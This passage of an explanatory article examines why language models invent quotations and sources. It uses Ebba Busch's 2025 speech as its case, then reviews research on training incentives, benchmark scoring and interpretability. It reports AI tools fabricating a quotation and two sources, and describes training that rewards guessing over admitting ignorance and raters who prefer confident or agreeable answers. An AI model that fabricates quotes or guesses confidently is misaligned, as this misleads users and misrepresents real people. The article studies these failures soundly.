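# Invented quotations and sources in AI-written speeches and documents: why language models produce them and how to keep them out

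## What is an invented quotation, and how does a language model come to write one?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People use them to draft speeches, articles, reports and court filings, and the drafts sometimes contain invented quotations or references to works that do not exist. Researchers say a model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. An invented quotation is one kind of hallucination. It puts in quotation marks words that the named person never said or wrote. A Swedish political speech from 2025 is a well-documented case.

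On 27 June 2025 Ebba Busch, leader of the Christian Democrats and at the time Sweden's deputy prime minister, spoke at Almedalen, the country's annual political festival on Gotland. The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* describes it as arguably her most high-profile speech of the year. She read out a string of quotations from Swedish feminists that portrayed men as violent or dangerous. Some were old, including a 23-year-old remark by the politician Gudrun Schyman and one from 2005 by Ireen von Wachenfeldt, a former chair of the women's organisation Roks. Busch then called the cultural writer Elina Pahnke the angriest of them all and attributed this quotation to her: "Men's power is not an abstraction - it is concrete, and it crushes lives."

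Pahnke, a freelance journalist, had no memory of writing that. She searched for the sentence, found no evidence that she had written it, and asked the Christian Democrats where they had got it. On 14 August, almost seven weeks after the speech, she published the story in the newspaper Aftonbladet. Busch apologised on Facebook the same evening and wrote that the quotation had come from a search with an AI tool. Niklas's blog post *Ebba Busch lies, singles out a journalist in a speech* translates parts of Pahnke's account and all of Busch's apology. The blog is openly hostile to Busch and in places gets Pahnke's first name wrong, so its translations deserve more weight than its commentary.

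Her staff had also asked the tool for its source, and it named two. One was a deleted post on X, for which it gave a date, a status number and counts of likes and retweets. The other was an article in issue 48 of the newspaper Arbetet from 2017. Busch pointed out that both were hard to verify, since Arbetet's issue was not available digitally and only Pahnke's followers could see her X account. She concluded that the tool had probably made up the sources as well. A language model writes sources by the same process as quotations, so it can invent either. Her post does not make clear whether staff asked for the source before the speech and believed the answer, or asked only after Pahnke's complaint.

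Pahnke did find a similar sentence in the headline of a text that her Aftonbladet colleague Tone Schunnesson had written about five years earlier: "Misogyny is not abstraction - it kills women". The two sentences share a theme and a construction. The model may have absorbed Schunnesson's headline and attributed a reworked version to the wrong woman. But nobody can establish that from the resemblance alone, because "this is not an abstraction, it does real harm" is a common turn of phrase in political writing.

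Busch did not say which tool her staff had used. The OECD's AI incident monitor names ChatGPT in its entry *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, but that summary is labelled as written by an AI system. The entry also lists a 15 August headline about a prominent Aftonbladet figure who wanted the party to publish its prompt, the request that staff had typed. The prompt would show whether staff had asked for Pahnke's words in particular or for angry feminists in general.

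Opposition politicians were scathing, partly because the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had admitted earlier that month to consulting AI tools on political questions. Niels Paarup-Pedersen of the Centre Party told reporters that anyone who knows anything knows these models hallucinate, though that doesn't explain how it happens.

### How a model writes a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. A surname like Pahnke would probably take two or three. The model uses the sequence of tokens so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. A thousand-word draft requires well over a thousand repetitions of this process.

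Suppose the text so far is "Men's power is not an". The model gives each candidate a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is a setting called temperature. If only three candidates matter, with made-up scores of 3 for "abstraction", 2 for "accident" and 1 for "idea", their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they become about 87%, 12% and 2%. The software then draws a token at random in these proportions, which is called sampling, so the same request can produce a different answer on a second try. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top candidate. This makes the output more repeatable but doesn't make it true, since the most probable continuation may well be a sentence that nobody has ever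 said.

A language model treats an opening quotation mark as a token like any other. Readers take the mark to mean that the words after it are copied from a source, but the model's basic procedure has no step that switches to copying. The model goes on calculating probable next tokens, and whether they reproduce somebody's real words depends on how strongly the probabilities favour those words.

Reproducing a real sentence word for word is hard because the model must get every token right. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens and the model has a 90% chance of producing each one correctly, provided all the earlier ones are right. Its chance of getting the whole sentence right is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. At 99% per token, the chance rises to about 82%. Models can accurately reproduce lines that occur thousands of times in the training text, such as famous openings of novels, because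 the probability of each correct token is very close to 100%. The probabilities are unlikely to be that high for a freelance journalist's column from 2017.

The model calculates these probabilities from two things. The first is its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large collection of text, predicting each next token. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, using example answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and graded tasks, some of which can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The trained parameters hold a great deal of what the articles in that text had in common, including how an angry culture columnist sounds, but they don't hold a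 collection of articles in which the model could look up a sentence.

The second place is the input, often called the context. It consists of the operator's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far (including the model's own earlier answers) and any attached documents. Many chatbots can also search the web. The model writes a search query, and software runs it and adds the pages it finds to the input.

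Copying a quotation is much easier for a model than recalling one. If Busch's staff had pasted in ten of Pahnke's columns and asked for the sharpest sentence, the model could have copied the real words. It might still have changed a word, but anyone could have found the change by comparing the answer with the columns. When a model quotes from memory, the user has no source text to compare the answer with. Busch described a search with an AI tool, but people use "search" for both, so we don't know which took place.

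Readers also can't identify an invented quotation by its prose, because a sentence with no source behind it can be just as fluent as one the model has copied correctly. This affects the people who sign the text as much as its audience. Minerva Suvanto, who led the study presented in Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, says AI-assisted texts are often so well written and persuasive that their own authors may miss the errors. Her team estimated that 9.4% of motions in the Swedish parliament in 2025–2026 contained at least one AI-assisted paragraph, up from 1.7% three years earlier. The team examined only the language of the motions, so the figures indicate exposure to the risk but don't measure how many errors got through.

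### Five ways for a quotation or reference to fail

"The AI made it up" covers several different faults. The Busch case, with a few variations, can illustrate all of them.

| Fault | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation: the named person never said or wrote the words | Busch's sentence from Pahnke | Asking for the recording, transcript or publication in which the words first appeared; asking the person |
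| Altered quotation: a real quotation with changed wording, still in quotation marks | Suppose a speech had quoted Schunnesson's headline with "crushes" in place of "kills" | Comparing the words with the source, character by character |
| Misattribution: real words, wrong person or work | Suppose Busch had read out Schunnesson's headline correctly and credited Pahnke | Checking who wrote or spoke the words in the source |
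| Fabricated reference: the book, paper, case or page does not exist | The 2017 Arbetet article, if Busch is right that the tool invented it | Looking it up in an archive, catalogue or database |
| Unsupported citation: the source exists but does not say what the text claims | Suppose the tool had cited a real column by Pahnke about something else | Reading the source with the claim in hand |

Busch and Pahnke disagreed about how to classify the sentence. Busch apologised for attributing to Pahnke something she "did not say verbatim", and described the quotation as a paraphrase of things said in other contexts, which would make it close to an altered quotation. Pahnke wrote that she had not been misquoted, because the whole thing was made up. Her account is more convincing, because an altered quotation needs an original and Busch's apology does not identify one by Pahnke. If the original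 was Schunnesson's headline, the tool both reworded it and attributed it to someone else, and Pahnke had still never written the sentence used on stage.

In a case that is harder to classify, The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to Press Gazette, though he had not used those words. Such a summary can represent his opinions fairly, but putting it in quotation marks makes it a fabricated quotation, because readers take the marks to mean that he used those exact words. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which retracted an article containing AI-generated quotations, states the standard: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

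The faults need separate checks because a text can pass one check and fail another. A misattributed quotation will pass a word-for-word comparison because the words match. Following a link or finding a title in a catalogue confirms that a source exists, but it won't catch an unsupported citation, which names a real source. Someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

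Fabricated quotations are hard to disprove. When a search for the words finds nothing, the words may not exist, or they may be somewhere the search does not reach, and the checker cannot tell which. Busch's staff received two sources, a deleted post on a closed account and a newspaper issue without a digital edition, and a search could reach neither. A checker who tries to prove a quotation false may never finish, so it is much easier to leave out any quotation for which nobody can produce the original.

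### Hallucination, lying and ordinary error

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information, and separates them from most human misinformation on the ground that the system has no intent to deceive. A liar believes that a statement is false and wants somebody else to believe it. A model can produce the false quotation without any such aim, through the same calculation that produces its true sentences. (Whether a model could ever deceive in a fuller sense is a separate question, and the definition of hallucination does not depend on the answer.)

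Some people object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a fault of perception, and a chatbot perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for the false memories with which some patients fill gaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Others prefer "fabrication", which avoids the medical comparison but can sound like an accusation of intent.

The people who used the tool may still be at fault, even though the tool did not lie. Pahnke objected to the label "AI blunder" because she was troubled that a deputy prime minister had singled out an individual journalist and spread a falsehood about what she had written. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by a researcher to whom a European journalist's AI tool had attributed invented words, likewise argues that blaming a chatbot does little to hold anyone accountable.

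When people misquote each other, they usually start from something real and drift from it. Nobody in *Casablanca* says "Play it again, Sam", but Ingrid Bergman's character does say "Play it, Sam". Even Busch's false sentence has begun to drift, since it opens with "Men's power" in The Local and "power" in Niklas's translation. People also invent quotations outright, but they generally know they are doing it. A language model's invented quotation is unusual because it has no original behind it and nobody decided to invent it.

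Finally, a model can repeat somebody else's mistake. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact. Shao treats this as a hallucination, which it is on a broad definition, since the output was false and stated confidently. For anyone checking a draft, though, it differs from the Busch quotation because it had a real source. A reader who followed the citation would have found the bees there, and a word-for-word comparison would have found no discrepancy, because the error was in the source itself. The same goes for a line that quotation websites have long credited to Einstein by mistake. A model that repeats it has invented nothing, and the only remedy is to go back past the websites to something Einstein wrote.

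## Why does training produce models that invent details instead of admitting ignorance?

A model can pick up false statements from its training text, but it would invent some even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved this for pretraining, under some simplifying assumptions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026). The same four authors had released a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025, when three of them worked at OpenAI.

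Their explanation is partly about statistics and partly about incentives. Pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it had no way to learn. Post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but developers mostly compare models on tests that score that answer zero, the same as a wrong guess.

### Judging texts and writing them

Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts a model might write into errors, which contain at least one falsehood, and valid texts, which include "I don't know." They assume, in the model's favor, that the training text contains no errors. After pretraining, the model gives every possible text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its error rate is the total probability of all the errors, or the chance that the next text it writes contains a falsehood.

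Judging a finished text looks easier than writing one. Suppose somebody hands over texts one at a time and asks whether each is valid. Half of them come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge:

1. Compute the probability that the model gives to the text.
2. Divide 1 by the number of possible errors to get a threshold.
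3. Accept the text as valid if its probability is above the threshold, and reject it otherwise.

The judge's misclassification rate is the share of texts it gets wrong. Theorem 1 connects this rate to how often the same model errs as a writer:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, E is the number of errors, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is.

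Suppose the only possible texts are the 365 dates that could be a certain person's birthday, and the training text doesn't mention the right one. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That verdict is correct for the 364 false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, and twice that is 1. V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, so the theorem puts the error rate at 363/364 or more. The actual rate is 364/365, and both figures round to 99.7%.

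The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. The judge accepts a false text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so the model would write that text more than 1/E of the time. In the test, the same text has a weight of only half of 1/E. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging.

The argument needs one more step to cover valid texts that are wrongly rejected. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the training source. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E. The rest of that total probability must be on errors.

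V/E is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right. For a yes-or-no question, it is too large for the theorem to be useful. A separate proof covers multiple choice.

δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training source. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, but δ checks only a single threshold. A model can pass this check without having learned any facts, as in the birthday example.

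In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the work, Vempala raises the objection that a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows for this through δ. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so δ is large and the lower limit on errors falls to zero. But pretraining doesn't normally produce such a model. If a model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little probability as a group, scaling the group's probability up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce δ. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which the preprint reproduces, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

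The proof would apply equally to a system that produced whole documents at once, as long as training had fitted it to a body of text. It doesn't rely on the fact that models write one word at a time, which people often blame for hallucination.

### Facts that appear only once

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often a model will meet a fact that was missing from its training text. The estimate is the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If you remove one statement at random from the training text, the remaining statements will lack its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once, so the chance of this equals the singleton rate. The next statement the model meets comes from the same source as the removed one, so the singleton rate is also a good estimate of the chance that its fact is new to the model.

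If the missing facts follow no pattern, the model can only guess at them. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the true answers as if they were drawn at random after training, since training gave no information about them. Whatever the judge accepts or rejects, it will then be wrong about these answers half the time on average. Because the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, it must be at least about as high as the share of unseen facts.

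If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a birthday that appears only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which come to about two percentage points for a collection of 100 million statements, so the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise this lower limit by much in this setting.

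The singletons are used only to estimate how much is missing from the training text. A model with a perfect memory would get every singleton right but would still have to guess the missing birthdays. Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times, so the lower limit on errors is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Newspaper quotations can serve as an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose the training text contains many remarks by local politicians, and 60% of the statements reporting them concern a remark that one newspaper printed once. If users' questions had the same mix, a pretrained model would produce false quotations at least about 60% of the time. (The authors call the assumption about the mix unrealistic, and expect more errors when it fails.)

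But quotations differ somewhat from birthdays, because the theorem treats the answers as random and a politician's opinions are not. A model that has read a dozen of Elina Pahnke's columns could guess her view of male power, because columnists repeat themselves, but it could not work out the exact words of a column it had never seen. It would then produce a false quotation that is more convincing because it roughly matches her opinion.

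Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100%, the share of hallucinated facts rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This share can stay below the singleton rate because the models were not perfectly calibrated. Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on made-up biographies and again found fewer hallucinations where fewer facts were singletons.

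The researchers also made calibration worse on purpose. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in a model called T5-Small, without making it less accurate than it had been before the repeats. The reduction probably wouldn't be as large in chatbots. The two GPT-2 models in the study, whose design is closer to that of chatbots, improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repeats came early. Late repeats made them worse. The test supports the link between rare facts and hallucination, but only in toy settings, and Kalai and Vempala, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the study for the journal.

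### Well-known facts that models still get wrong

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton theorem doesn't explain them very well, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Researchers want people to know about their work, so a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as the author's home page, a CV, a publication server and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low.

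This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a minimum and allows for other causes. The paper suggests that one cause is how a neural network stores the information, which makes it less reliable than a database of titles. It compares this with older models that predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, however much text it trains on. The analogy is reasonable, but the paper has no experiment showing that storage causes invented references.

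A July 2026 test gives another reason to doubt that missing knowledge is the whole explanation. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. They put 2,925 of these questions to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, with web search switched off. In the setting that gave only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the wrong answers came from models that answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

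Hu and colleagues think that models tend to choose the answer more commonly associated with the terms in a question, even when it is wrong. Their example asks which physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because his name appears so often with relativity in its training text. Their mathematical argument is weak because it assumes that the question's wording favours neither candidate, then concludes that the model picks the more frequent one. Their experiment is better evidence, but it made models choose between two names, so it can't show whether they would have abstained if allowed.

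This study did not include requests for quotations, but if models handle them the same way, a model could have learned who made a remark and still credit it to someone more famous who often speaks on the subject. More training text would not necessarily prevent such misattributions.

### What a guess is worth

Vempala says in his talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The second half of the Nature paper is about why this hasn't happened.

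Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. This is true even if its chance of being right is 3% or 1 in 365. But if each wrong answer loses 3 points, the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know", which still scores 0.

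More generally, if a model has a probability c of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns c − (1 − c) × L on average. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above some threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint has 2 for 75%, which is a misprint.)

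Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points, and a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show that accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 points per hundred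 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should use what they call an open rubric, stating the penalty in the question. A model can then guess less when the penalty is higher. GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini in accuracy because it abstained more often. When the researchers told it that only correct answers counted, it nearly stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions.

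They then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is a simple consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 the researchers tried this with four leading models of the time on all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check and then with it. The wrong-answer percentages follow from the published scores.

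| Model | Correct, no rules stated | Wrong, no rules stated | Score when told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

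With no rules stated, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about a leaderboard would leave it out. With open rubrics, the check improved every score.

The gains in the "told to guess" column are less impressive than they look. The instructions ruled out abstaining, so the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. The column therefore shows that a developer with two answers can use them in whichever way the rules reward, but not that abstaining can raise accuracy.

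Open rubrics also didn't make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher, so the models were overestimating their chances of being right even when given the rules.

None of this proves that leaderboards keep hallucination going. The experiment shows which choice a scoring rule would reward, but the paper documents no case in which a company rejected a fix because it lowered accuracy. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Developers also choose their own training rewards, whatever the public benchmarks measure. Outside a laboratory, people rarely state a penalty for a false answer, even when they ask for a quotation, though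 nobody knows what Ebba Busch's staff typed.

### When the score becomes the training signal

There is more direct evidence that scoring changes behaviour when developers use the score as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the grader gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, a false answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so the reward does not favour abstaining. The alternative reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer.

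Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents answered an average of 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% wrongly across four question sets, and abstained on the rest. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% wrongly, and never abstained. After training with the three-way reward, it answered 31.0% correctly and 20.5% wrongly. The right-or-wrong reward therefore led to about three times as many wrong answers as the three-way reward, although the model and the kind of training question were the same.

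The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much, and *KARL* (2026) describes how it can get stuck doing so. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only false ones and "I don't know". Abstaining scores above average in every such group, so the model does it more and more, until all its answers to a question are the same and training has nothing left to compare. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, using the model's several answers to a question as a sign of how confident it is. This method beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets without losing accuracy, a modest improvement. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger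 models.

Most assistants have also gone through preference training, the part of post-training that uses human judgements. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Some of these preferences have little to do with whether an answer is true. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

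The measured effects of preference training are mixed. Wei and colleagues included a preference-trained version of each model for comparison. For Llama, the average share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, and correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%, although on one of the four question sets wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3%. For Qwen 2.5, the other model, hardly anything changed. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites earlier work in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Human raters can recognise a popular myth but are much less likely to notice a wrong date in an obscure biography, so preference training may help more with myths.

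GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. A model that doesn't hallucinate has to be badly calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1, because it abstains far more often than its training text does. So a loss of calibration can come from useful caution or from overconfidence, and only the share of wrong answers shows which.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, which they define as any difference between a model's output and the correct output. They adapt an argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor. They list all the models and all possible questions, then choose a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second question that differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model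 is then wrong on at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on quotations. Its "correct answers" are defined only to contradict the models, and a system that could look up Pahnke's columns could quote them accurately. Xu and colleagues say their main theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as a database.

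Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) further object, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that infinitely many failures can still be extremely rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired. But their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone has enough data. There isn't enough for a remark that one newspaper printed once, or that the training text left out, and the singleton theorem applies to that situation.

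The dispute depends mostly on how one counts "I don't know". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which offers another proof that hallucination is inevitable, treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, so a model cannot escape the problem by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint's example of a system that never hallucinates combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Even Xu and colleagues concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

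OpenAI's position is more useful for anyone deciding whether to trust a draft, because a false quotation may be read out on a stage, while "I don't know" only loses the user some time. But a system that answers only from a fixed list isn't much use for writing speeches. The preprint cites theoretical work in which a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Developers can choose a balance between these two failures, but they can't have a model that answers everything and is never wrong.

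To abstain at the right moments, a model must also be able to recognize, at least roughly, which questions it can't answer reliably. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can to some extent evaluate their own answers. According to OpenAI, a small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily than a large one. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer to each question is.

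### From one answer to a whole speech

Nearly all of this theory and evidence concerns single questions with short answers, whereas a speech or report makes dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues fit such texts into their framework by counting a document as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Suppose a speech makes 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right independently of the others. The chance that all are right is 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55%, so nearly half of such speeches would count as errors. This way of counting gives speakers a fair idea of the risk of error, but it treats a slightly wrong founding date the same as an invented quotation attributed to a journalist. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination.

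Abstaining also means something different in a speech, because a model asked for a ten-minute address rarely replies with only "I don't know". The careful response is to leave out the doubtful quotation, or to mark a gap and ask for a source. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong tests give no credit for omitting dubious details or asking for clarification, but their experiment doesn't measure either behaviour, and neither do the question sets that Wei and colleagues used. So it's unclear how well a model that has learned to abstain on SimpleQA would avoid inventing details in a speech.

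Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing and the scoring counts only correct answers, guessing still gives the model a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

Long texts are also harder to score than short answers, which can be compared with a key. A speech has no key, so developers often use another language model to grade it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, such graders favour longer answers and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Penalising invented quotations would therefore do little good unless the grader looked up every quotation in its source.

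## What happens when a model is asked for a quotation it does not have?

A speechwriter working on an address about arts funding asks a chatbot, with web search switched off, for a quotation in which a named critic says that subsidised theatre has lost its nerve. The critic reviews plays for a regional newspaper and may never have written anything like that. The model can decline, or it can start writing a sentence in quotation marks.

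Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model before it answers. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that appear whenever the text has a certain property, such as mentioning a basketball player. They can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model is running. If the answer changes, the feature probably helps to cause the answer.

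### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, found features that push it towards apologising for not knowing. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names make them stronger. When the question is about somebody famous, features that respond to known people and known answers suppress these default features, and the model answers.

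The researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan but gave an apology instead of a sport for Batkin. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport more or less at random. Suppressing those features during the Jordan question sometimes made the answer sound unsure. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have much effect, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

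In the same model, a familiar name could lead to a false attribution. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them enough produced a refusal. The familiar name seems to have been enough to trigger an answer, although the model had no reliable memory of a paper by him.

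Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and to a player called "Michael Joordan".

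The researchers then asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly every time, while strengthening the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

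The unknown-name feature also affected how the model looked up facts. Models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one token to another, and some attention components mainly fetch facts about a name. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, these components drew less information from the name, even if it was famous.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant, yet the same features influenced refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing familiarity signal. This would help explain the Karpathy error, since a signal that a name is familiar doesn't show whether the model has learned the particular fact the user wants.

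If quotations work the same way, a model may be more likely to invent one for our critic than for somebody completely unknown. The model may have seen her name often enough in training to recognise it without learning a single sentence she wrote. This is an inference, because these experiments tested sports, birthplaces and paper titles, not a person's exact words.

### Models can detect an unfamiliar name and still answer

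A familiarity signal prevents invention only if the model acts on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to.

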